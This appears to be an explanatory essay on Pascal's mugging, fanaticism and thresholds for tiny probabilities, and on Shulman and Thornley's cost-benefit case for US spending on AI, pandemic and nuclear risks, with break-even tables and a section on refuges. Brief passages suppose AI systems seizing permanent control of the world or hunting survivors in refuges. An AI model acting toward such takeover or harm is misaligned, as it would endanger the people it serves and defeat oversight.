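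Under Thorstad's model, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the future is worth only about 4 billion lives, using Balfour's population figure. Buying the pint then saves four millionths of a life in expectation, or about two hours, and Pascal would do more good by donating the £2 for bednets. This mugging therefore depends on the assumption of a long and fairly safe future as well as on Pascal's willingness to gamble.

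Balfour's mugger then argues that Pascal will face the same problem all day, since every action has some tiny chance of causing or preventing a catastrophe. If Pascal drives to a shop near an important diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal responds with an equally far-fetched story about another shop, whose bright orange packaging might put a future leader in an aggressive mood, and suggests treating the two risks as equal. The mugger replies that they are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and with so much at stake, the slightest difference determines which shop he should choose. An expected-value maximizer would have to choose groceries, and perhaps even commit murder, based on the effect on extinction risk.

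### The case for accepting the gamble

These stories make fanaticism look absurd, but it follows from premises that look harmless. Wilkinson sets out an argument, originally Nicholas Beckstead's, that doesn't assume expected value theory. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or save 10^10 lives with a probability of 0.999999. The second option seems clearly better, because it saves 10 billion times as many people with only a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Next, you could save 10^(10^10) lives with a probability of 0.999999^2, and so on. Each step saves vastly more lives if it succeeds, but makes success very slightly less likely.

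After about 7 million trades the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, after 14 million it is 1 in a million, and after 41 million it is 1 in 10^18. If each gamble is better than the one before it, the last must be better than saving one life for certain, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. The argument needs two premises. One is *transitivity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The other, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight proportional fall in its probability.

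Many people would rather reject the second premise than accept the conclusion. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings show that people ignore probabilities they should take seriously, but not that a gamble with a 1 in 10^18 chance of success is a good one. The argument for fanaticism itself relies on intuitions about prizes too large for anyone to imagine.

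Wilkinson therefore adds an argument about consistency. Suppose that no prize at some tiny probability is better than saving a million lives for certain. If a large enough prize at that probability could still be better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying all the stakes by a million can reverse the ranking of two gambles, even though this leaves their structure unchanged and, on Wilkinson's assumptions, every life counts equally. If no prize at that probability could be better than saving even one life, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. He finds both results harder to believe than fanaticism.

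### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem is general. In its example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap seems worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

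A theory that favours every swap and respects transitivity is *reckless*, their term for something nearly identical to Wilkinson's fanaticism. A *timid* theory rejects at least one swap, however large the new prize and however small the added risk. The third option is to deny transitivity and hold that every swap is an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about that last option. One problem with it arises if the devil offers all the tickets at once. If the first is better than the last, then every ticket is worse than some other, so there is no best one to pick.

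Recklessness conflicts with a simple principle about gambles: if one option is better than every possible result of another, it is the better option. The conflict appears in the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so an expected-value maximizer prefers it to any result it could actually produce. After playing one such gamble, they would trade whatever they won for a chance to play a second, even though the two gambles were equally good beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory. They also show that, on very weak assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, as in Pascal's original wager.

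The drawback of timidity is clearest in a case about saving lives. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being activated, and saves 1,000 people if it is. An engineer offers to change it so that, if activated, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This seems a great improvement, because an activated machine would almost always save ten times as many people, and otherwise only one fewer. The engineer can repeat the offer, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory could rank this below the original machine, and every timid theory must imply a similar ranking in some case.

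Someone undecided between recklessness and timidity may still have to act recklessly. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle uncertainty about values as expected utility theory recommends, anyone who gives recklessness any credence at all must act recklessly.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to their paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024). He thinks people can set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox or bad results, as humans have done for almost all of their history. This seems sensible advice for someone facing the devil, but it is less helpful for decisions about extinction, where the stakes are huge but the probabilities may be ordinary. Someone making those decisions needs to know whether decision theory fails in this case.

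### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends this policy, named it *Nicolausian discounting*. He argues that maximizing expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but people live only once and cannot repeat an unlikely gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson thinks this is reasonable when only one's own life is at stake. But he says that countless people take gambles in moral decisions, and some will succeed. This reply applies better to separate attempts to save different people than to preventing extinction, because there is only one humanity to save.

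The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that any sensible theory lets people ignore outcomes whose probability is zero. Since nobody can calculate with perfect precision, he says, it must also let them ignore outcomes whose probability is within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule would need a margin of its own, and the next rule another, until people could ignore everything. Kosonen (2021) argues that ignoring small probabilities also solves a separate puzzle in population ethics, which gives the policy some support independent of Pascal's mugging.

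The simplest version of the policy fails because it depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. A coin toss might offer a 50% chance of ten happy years. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and someone who ignored each of them would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas repair the policy with what they call *tail discounting*, which ignores the best and worst ends of the distribution instead. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, an outcome counts only for breaking ties if the chance of a result at least as good, or of one at least as bad, is below 1 in 100,000.

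The most serious objection to the repaired version concerns probabilities near the threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. The repaired version also still favors long shots just above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any certain good, some finite prize at a probability of 0.000011 is better. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a vague threshold might soften these results.

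### A ceiling on value

Many economists avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on utility, with each extra benefit adding less than the one before. Small probabilities still count in proportion to their size, but the mugger can't offset a tiny probability by promising more, because beyond some point a larger promise adds almost no utility.

A ceiling on value is fairly plausible for money, and perhaps for the length of one person's life. Even in these cases, it can require extreme caution about gambles at ordinary odds. Suppose 10^10 happy years would bring someone very close to the ceiling, and they must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives them either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery, and the second gives them either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. The ceiling implies that they should choose the first, because the extra second of misery outweighs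 all the extra happy years.

The strongest objection to a ceiling on the value of the whole world is that it makes the importance of helping people depend on unrelated events. If happy civilizations flourished in distant galaxies long ago, the world's total value may already be close to the limit. Greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then add almost no value. Wilkinson makes a similar objection, that the welfare of ancient Egyptians could change which of two charities a donor should support today.

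A ceiling on value can even encourage bets on tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records of a happy past are forged. If the records are accurate, the world's value is already near the ceiling, so further benefits barely matter. A policy that helps a few people only if the records are forged could therefore be better than one that helps everyone if the records are accurate, even though they almost certainly are.

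### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan accept expected value theory but deny that the mugger's offer has any net expected value. In their continuation of the story, a stranger points out that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing to pay. Pascal has no reason to consider this less likely than the mugger's own promise, but the mugger has drawn his attention only to the promise. Once Pascal includes both possibilities in his calculation, they cancel, much as the many possible gods with opposite demands cancel in a familiar reply to Pascal's wager.

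On this view, nobody may ignore a probability just because it is small. Hiller and Hasan think drivers should take into account the slight risk that their emissions will make the world worse, since harm is more likely than benefit. They also argue that the mugger's request is evidence against his claim, because someone with unlimited powers would have little need for a wallet.

Yudkowsky had already raised the main objection, which is that the possibilities must cancel exactly. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference between the two probabilities would outweigh everything else. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to assign more expected value to one side than to the other. That is plausible for a mugger from another dimension. But they concede that if the two sides did differ, perhaps Pascal should pay, so their reply lets him refuse this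 mugger but does not reject fanaticism. They say it answers Balfour only where the tiny risks are symmetrical, as they believe they are in at least some of his examples.

### Three risk reductions

Suppose three programmes would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 1,000 (0.1 percentage points), 1 in a million and 1 in 10^18 respectively. The smallest reduction is comparable to Bostrom's most extreme example. The table shows what each view implies, with any values given in expected lives.

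| View | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 10^14 future lives | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.0001 |
| Expected value, 10^24 future lives | 10^21 | 10^18 | 1 million |
| Ignore any chance of making a difference below 1 in 100,000 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Same, but below one in a billion | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| Smith's preferred threshold | Counts | Counts | Counts |
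| Ceiling equal to saving a trillion lives | 1 billion | 1 million | 0.000001 |
| Many muggers | Counts if evidence shows a net reduction | Same | Same |

The threshold views differ because the arguments for having a threshold don't determine where it should be. Smith's argument requires some margin of error but doesn't determine its size. In the version he prefers, the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is below the probability of its least likely outcome, so it rules out none of the three programmes. Beckstead and Thomas use 1 in 100,000 only as an illustration, and Brennan thinks people get confused at roughly one in a billion. One participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views suggested a threshold of about 1 in 1,000 for a problem on the scale of AI alignment, which would make even the largest reduction a borderline case.

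It also matters whether the threshold applies to the probability of an outcome or to the probability of making a difference. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5%. Extinction and survival are both much more likely than 1 in 100,000, so tail discounting removes neither, and even a change of one in 10^18 in their probabilities counts in full. Tail discounting removes only futures that are themselves improbable, such as settling the Solar System if the chance of that is one in a billion. To reject the smallest programme however large the future may be, one has to ignore small chances of *making a difference*, as is assumed in the table.

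That policy leads to different conclusions depending on how one divides up the work. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that the chance of his knocking Pascal out is the sum of the negligible chances that he does so in each quadrillionth of a second. Similarly, a programme that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 1,000 might consist of a million steps that each lower it by one in a billion. Someone using a threshold of 1 in 100,000 will count the programme's benefits when judging it as a whole but ignore them when judging each step separately. This matters most to individual donors and researchers, who each contribute a small part.

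The height of a ceiling on value matters less for the two larger programmes. Even if the whole future could be worth no more than saving 10 billion lives, a one-in-a-million reduction would be worth 10,000 lives. The smallest programme would be worth one life only if the ceiling were at least 10^18 lives.

Under the many-muggers reply, the programmes differ only in the evidence for them. A programme that really lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 might be supported by research that shows how. It is hard to imagine evidence that an action lowers the risk by one in 10^18 rather than raising it by the same amount. But claims of large reductions need evidence too, including those that people make for AI safety work.

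Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, has written that he disclaims "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He says he regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" because people now apply it to any appeal with high stakes, even when the odds aren't low. He argues that several technologies could decide humanity's fate, so if one project has only a minute chance of affecting the outcome, some other project should have a better chance, and effort should go to that one instead.

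He doesn't consider a small contribution to a promising effort Pascalian. One more dollar for a project with a serious chance of success raises that chance only slightly, which he thinks is unavoidable in any large undertaking that either succeeds or fails. He would call the reasoning Pascalian only if the entire route to a good outcome were very unlikely to work and someone used the size of the payoff to end the discussion. His position depends on there being projects with a reasonable chance of success, and some readers have asked him whether people should turn to other risks if the chance of making AI safe is extremely low.

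## Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for government spending

Shulman and Thornley claim that the US government could buy a package of measures against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war that has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within ten years. That is a much better chance of success than anything Pascal's mugger offers. They argue that the package passes a standard cost-benefit test even if future generations don't matter at all.

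Shulman and Thornley cite the judge Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) as a precedent for using cost-benefit analysis on disasters of this kind. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, argued in 2015 that people can justify more work against catastrophes without appealing to benefits in the far future. Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) also uses the language of cost-effectiveness, but Shulman and Thornley reject its method. They say Matheny counts future generations when he estimates how much good a measure does, then compares the result with the thresholds that governments use for ordinary spending.

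The two methods produce very different valuations. Suppose a measure lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, it saves 100,000 lives in expectation, and a government that pays $7 million per life should be willing to spend up to $700 billion on it. If only the 330 million people in the United States count, it saves a third of a life in expectation and is worth about $2.3 million, before any discounting. Shulman and Thornley object that funding everything that passes Matheny's test would require a government to spend more than most of its citizens could accept.

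### The calculation

They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill at least 5 billion people. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one of these disasters happens is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

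If the risk is the same in every decade, this comes to about 1.85% per decade. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of under 9 billion, so each person's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which lowers the figure to roughly 1%. That is about ten times an American's chance of dying in a car accident over the same period.

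The measures they propose, with their costs over ten years, are as follows.

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would look for new pathogens in rivers and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
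| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round this up to "less than $400 billion". They expect the package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people saves 181,500 lives in expectation. In 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at about $7 million to $16.5 million. At $7 million each, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion.

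Finally, Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit. To be cautious, they use the higher of the two official rates, 7%, and assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the ten years. The discounted benefit is $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10, or $646 billion, which is 1.6 times the cost.

Some of that benefit goes to children born during the decade. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs. The argument therefore works even on the narrowest person-affecting view, and for a taxpayer who cares only about Americans.

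Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1. With that figure, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion and the benefit-cost ratio is over 20. Most of the increase comes from their own judgement of how well the package would work, which multiplies the benefit by five. The department's VSL and the lower discount rate together multiply it by about 2.5. With the same VSL and discount rate but a reduction of 0.1 points, the ratio is 4.

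They also leave out some benefits. The same measures would prevent smaller disasters and protect people in other countries. Some deaths may also deserve a higher VSL. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher one for cancer deaths, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant than dying in an accident. Shulman and Thornley think deaths in a nuclear winter deserve a higher VSL for the same reason.

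### What the AI programme has to achieve

Nearly all of the money in the package is for pandemics. AI safety and governance would get $10 billion over a decade, about 3% of the itemised cost. That money would pay for research on making powerful AI systems do what people intend, on understanding what happens inside them, and on the rules and institutions that should govern their development. Shulman and Thornley estimate that existing spending on this work is less than $100 million a year, so the package would increase it at least tenfold.

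A ratio for the whole package says little about so small a part of it. But their figures also show how much the AI programme would have to reduce the risk to be worth its price. If a reduction of 0.1 points, or 0.001, is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion is the value of a reduction of

0.001 × ($10 billion ÷ $646 billion) ≈ 0.0000155, or about 1 in 65,000.

Counting only Americans alive today changes this to 1 in 52,000, and using the main VSL with a 3% discount rate changes it to 1 in 161,000. These figures are for a catastrophe that kills five people in nine. Extinction would kill everyone, so on the cautious figures a programme that prevents extinction breaks even at 1 in 117,000. In their 2023 draft guidance on cost-benefit analysis, White House officials recommended break-even calculations of this kind to agencies that can't estimate how much a rule would change the probability of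 a catastrophe.

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk per century is equivalent to about 1.05% per decade if the risk is constant. On his estimate, the AI programme's benefits would cover its cost if it reduced the decade's risk by one part in 680.

Safety regulators often act on smaller changes in each person's risk than this. About 41,000 Americans, or 1 in 8,000, die on the roads every year. A rule that prevented 1% of those deaths would lower the average person's risk by 1 in 800,000 a year and, at $7 million per life, be worth about $2.9 billion a year. Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000 a year. At its break-even point, the AI programme would lower each American's risk of death by 1 in 117,000 over the decade, or about 1 in 1.2 million a year. It would save about 2,800 American lives in expectation, as many as a rule that prevented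 0.7% of road deaths for ten years.

The two policies differ, though, in how likely they are to save anyone. The road rule would almost certainly save hundreds of people a year, because small changes in millions of separate risks add up. The AI programme, at its break-even point, would have only a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Cost-benefit analysis treats the two policies as equally good because it counts only expected deaths. Someone who ignores small chances of making a difference might not, depending on their threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, they would still count the programme's benefits. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, they would support the programme only if it lowered the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points on its own, at which point its benefits would be about 65 times its cost. So the case for the AI programme doesn't require fanaticism, but anyone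 who rejects fanaticism has to ask how much the programme would reduce the risk, and not just whether the reduction exceeds the break-even point.

Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions allow a rough check. They put the risk from AI at only 0.1% for the century and assume that $1 billion would remove at least 1% of that risk. If the next $9 billion worked equally well, $10 billion would lower the century's risk by 1 in 10,000. A tenth of that reduction, or 1 in 100,000, would come in the first decade. This is just enough to justify the programme if the catastrophe is extinction, and not quite enough if it kills 5 billion people. With Ord's 10% risk in place of 0.1%, the same spending would lower the decade's risk by about 0.1 percentage points, and the programme would be easily justified. So people who agree about ethics and the effectiveness of the research can still disagree about the programme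 if they disagree about the baseline risk.

The cost of the AI work is also uncertain. The pandemic measures have published budgets, but Shulman and Thornley say only that the AI work "might cost up to $10 billion". If it cost ten times as much, the break-even risk reduction would be 1 in 6,500. Their figure covers research and policy work but not the cost to the public of delaying useful AI systems, so a law that slowed AI development would need a larger risk reduction to break even.

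### How firm the other inputs are

The package passes the cost-benefit test only if it lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley support that number with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 but differ in whatever we are unsure about. Each possibility appears as often as our evidence warrants, so if a Democrat has a 55% chance of winning the next presidential election, a Democrat wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, and they call this a low bar.

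The thought experiment illustrates what a reduction of 0.1 points means but provides no evidence that the package would achieve it. On Shulman and Thornley's estimates, a catastrophe happens in 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds, and the package would have to prevent one of these to achieve that reduction. That seems a fairly modest claim for $400 billion. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points is a much stronger claim, since the package would have to prevent more than a quarter of the catastrophes.

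Shulman and Thornley have better evidence for pandemics than for AI. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering their annual probability from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. These measures make up about 94% of the itemised spending, and they can pass the cost-benefit test without any estimate of the chance that billions of people will die. There is no usable long-run frequency for AI disasters of even moderate size, so the case for the AI programme depends entirely on judgements about something that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley make the AI programme look better supported than it is by including it with the pandemic measures.

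Mixing the risks also raises a technical problem. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) argues that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't evaluate each policy in isolation, because the decisions depend on one another. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin 2017) extends the analysis from disasters that destroy wealth to disasters that cause deaths. The decisions are linked partly because preventing an AI disaster does less good if a pandemic would have killed the same people first. On Ord's estimates, this hardly matters over ten years, since the chance of a catastrophic pandemic or nuclear war in that time is only about 0.8%. It would matter more over a century, or if the other risks are much higher than he estimates.

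Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war also measure different things. His 5% is the chance of a nuclear war, which would probably kill billions of people but not wipe out humanity. His 10% for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could include AI systems taking permanent control of the world while leaving most people alive. Shulman and Thornley treat every such AI catastrophe as killing at least 5 billion people. If only half were that deadly, the programme would have to lower the risk of AI catastrophe by about 1 in 32,000 to break even.

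Shulman and Thornley also assume that the risk stays constant from decade to decade, although they give reasons to doubt it. The most dangerous period for AI and engineered pandemics might be more than ten years away, and much of the nuclear risk may come from future technology that makes a first strike more tempting. They think better preparation in later decades partly offsets this. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which some forecasters expected the risk from AI to grow steeply. The superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. The specialists put it at 0.02% and 3%.

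If the superforecasters were right, the entire risk up to 2030 was one in a million, so even eliminating it would not justify spending $10 billion. If the specialists were right, removing about a twentieth of the risk would be enough. Research this decade could also help prevent a later catastrophe, though that benefit is worth less today. At a 7% annual discount rate, preventing a catastrophe twenty years away is worth about half as much as preventing one ten years away, and the break-even risk reduction becomes 1 in 33,000. For a catastrophe thirty years away, it is 1 in 17,000.

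The VSL is one of the stronger inputs, at least in one respect. Economists estimate it from small changes in risk, and it can be misleading for large ones. Although the catastrophe would kill most of humanity, the package lowers each American's risk by only about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is close to the changes that economists study. But economists can't learn from the wages of people in dangerous jobs whether the public would pay more to prevent everyone from dying together than to prevent the same number of separate deaths.

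### Is a ratio of 1.6 enough?

Ord raised detailed objections when Shulman and Thornley posted a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that the benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 is an average, while cost-benefit analysis tests whether each additional dollar is worth spending. If some measures in the package do much better than average, others do worse, and with an average this close to 1, some could easily fail the test. He expected a government following the test to spend notably less than $400 billion. He also thought analysts would be reluctant to base such a large decision on educated guesses about probabilities.

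Another commenter, who had worked on UK policy, doubted that a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 would persuade anyone in government. Public projects have overheads and often go wrong, so the commenter wanted a ratio of at least 3, and cited an estimate that public health programmes return 8.3 times their cost on average. By that standard, the package is worth having but is not a priority. The AI programme could match the average return on public health if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 7,800.

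Thornley replied that he and Shulman had chosen very cautious assumptions, and that each measure would plausibly pass the test by itself under more reasonable ones. He added a paragraph with less conservative ratios. This answers the objection for readers who trust the estimate of 0.5 points, but others are left with a ratio of about 4 if they use the department's main VSL for 2021 and a 3% discount rate.

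On the guesswork, he suggested that an unbiased estimate of the risk is just as likely to be too low as too high. But when the true risk is probably tiny and might be large, an unbiased estimate will usually be too high and occasionally much too low. An agency should still use it, because cost-benefit analysis depends on the average. The available estimates may be biased, though, since many of them come from people who chose to study these dangers because they found them worrying.

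The result also depends on the value an agency assigns to a life. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year in good health. At $100,000 per year of life, a 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, so the package only just passes. At $50,000, a threshold US researchers often cite, the reduction is worth half as much and the package fails. Shulman and Thornley reply that nobody has adjusted the $50,000 figure for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s, and that more careful estimates are higher. The AI programme can still pass at $50,000 if it reduces the risk by about 1 in 21,000.

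The case is weaker for smaller and poorer countries. Ord noted that the UK has about a fifth of the US population and, he thought, uses a VSL about a fifth as high. The benefits to its own citizens are therefore 25 times smaller, and the package fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. Even a benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. The UK could still justify funding the whole AI programme alone if the programme lowered the risk by 1 in 2,600.

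Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. If a measure costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the United States shouldn't fund it alone on the cautious figures, but a group of countries could gain by funding it together. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously difficult to reach even when everyone would benefit. Thornley took some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone and gain more if others joined.

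### The rules US agencies use now

Agencies set their own VSLs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated online) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.8 million for 2021. The department adjusts the figure every year for prices and real incomes, using a method it adopted in 2013. Part of the increase since 2021 is inflation, which would also make the package more expensive, so the ratio of benefits to costs has risen by less than the VSL.

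In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. The economist Kip Viscusi had told the commission that the proposal had no sound rationale, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The commission withdrew the policy on 24 February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages (PolicyRisk, *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*). Shulman and Thornley use one value for everyone, so the reversal doesn't affect their result.

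Discount rates have changed more. In its 2003 Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the office replaced it with a version that lowered the rate to 2% and explained when agencies could count effects outside the United States, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* describes. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, agencies began using the new version for proposed rules in March 2024, but the office rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version.

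President Trump had ordered the change. EDGI, a group that campaigns for public access to environmental data, mentions a legal objection to the order in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* and says that experts widely support the 2% rate. But one of the office's own reviewers concludes in *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* (2025) that most of the reviewers considered basic parts of the 2023 proposal unwise, including its treatment of discounting.

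The Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) sets new rates for the rest of 2026, but only for purposes such as deciding whether to lease or buy. The office states that these rates don't apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. For regulations, the rates are therefore 3% and 7% again, as in Shulman and Thornley's analysis.

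The table shows how the result would change with different official figures. It keeps the 0.1-point reduction and the $400 billion cost, and gives the break-even point for a $10 billion AI programme that prevents a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people.

| VSL | Discount rate | Value of a 0.1-point reduction | Ratio for the package | Break-even for the AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 | 1 in 65,000 |
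| $7 million | 3% | $945 billion | 2.4 | 1 in 95,000 |
| $14.2 million | 7% | $1.31 trillion | 3.3 | 1 in 131,000 |
| $14.2 million | 3% | $1.92 trillion | 4.8 | 1 in 192,000 |
| $14.2 million | 2% | $2.11 trillion | 5.3 | 1 in 211,000 |

The package passes the cost-benefit test in every row, so neither the 2023 reform nor its reversal changes the result. The return to the old rates matters little because Shulman and Thornley consider only the next ten years. They also count only American lives, so withdrawing the guidance on effects abroad does not affect their case.

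Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't oblige anyone to act. Federal agencies have had to compare costs and benefits for major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules when agencies paid too little attention to the results. But most of this package is spending, and Congress can decline to fund it even if the benefits exceed the costs. Ord thought such calculations have some influence on civil servants but very little on voters or politicians.

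For the AI programme, the break-even point varies by a factor of about three depending on which official numbers one uses, but the expected benefit of the same research changes by a factor of 100 between Ord's estimate of the baseline risk and the one Greaves and MacAskill assumed.

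## Refuges: where cost-benefit policy and longtermist policy differ

Refuges are large, well-equipped shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. They are Shulman and Thornley's main example of *pure longtermist goods*, which do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. An AI safety programme can pass a cost-benefit test because it protects the people who pay for it, whereas a refuge would protect very few of those who paid for it.

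Cost-benefit analysis and longtermism can value the same refuge very differently. Suppose there is a 1% chance this decade of a catastrophe that would kill everyone outside a refuge, and the US government can build one for 10,000 Americans. If the refuge has a one-in-ten chance of working, it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and saves 10 occupants in expectation. At $7 million per life, that benefit is worth $70 million, so the refuge passes a cost-benefit test only if it costs less than $7,000 per place, even before discounting. Longtermists also count future lives, and on the cautious estimate of 10^14 of them, the refuge saves 100 billion in expectation.

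That figure assumes a long and fairly safe future. Under Thorstad's model, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the refuge saves at most 50 million future lives in expectation. If rebuilding took five centuries, the refuge would save about a third as many, because the survivors would face the same risk while they rebuilt. That is still more than a million times the number of present lives it saves.

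Refuges would probably work better against a pandemic or a nuclear winter than against AI, because an AI system trying to kill everyone might search for survivors. For AI, cost-benefit policy and longtermist policy therefore differ less over refuges than over how much money to spend and how much delay to accept for prevention.

### The overshoot objection

Shulman and Thornley call a policy "strong longtermist" if it rests on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They object that this premise justifies far more than extra spending on catastrophes. A government that counted 10^14 future lives at $7 million each would pay up to $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output, to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million.

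Shulman and Thornley describe what such a government might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a very small existential risk. It could build colonies underground or in remote places, permanently isolate their residents, and train them to restart civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending that has little effect on existential risk, such as Social Security, much medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation would also deprive people of new consumer goods and cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democratic government could sustain such a policy, because most citizens would withdraw their support.

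A large sacrifice can be justified if it greatly reduces risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction from AI. Shulman and Thornley object specifically to extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk.

### Does cost-benefit policy achieve almost as much?

Shulman and Thornley think a government could avoid these extremes and still reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist government would, if it funded every measure that passes a cost-benefit test.

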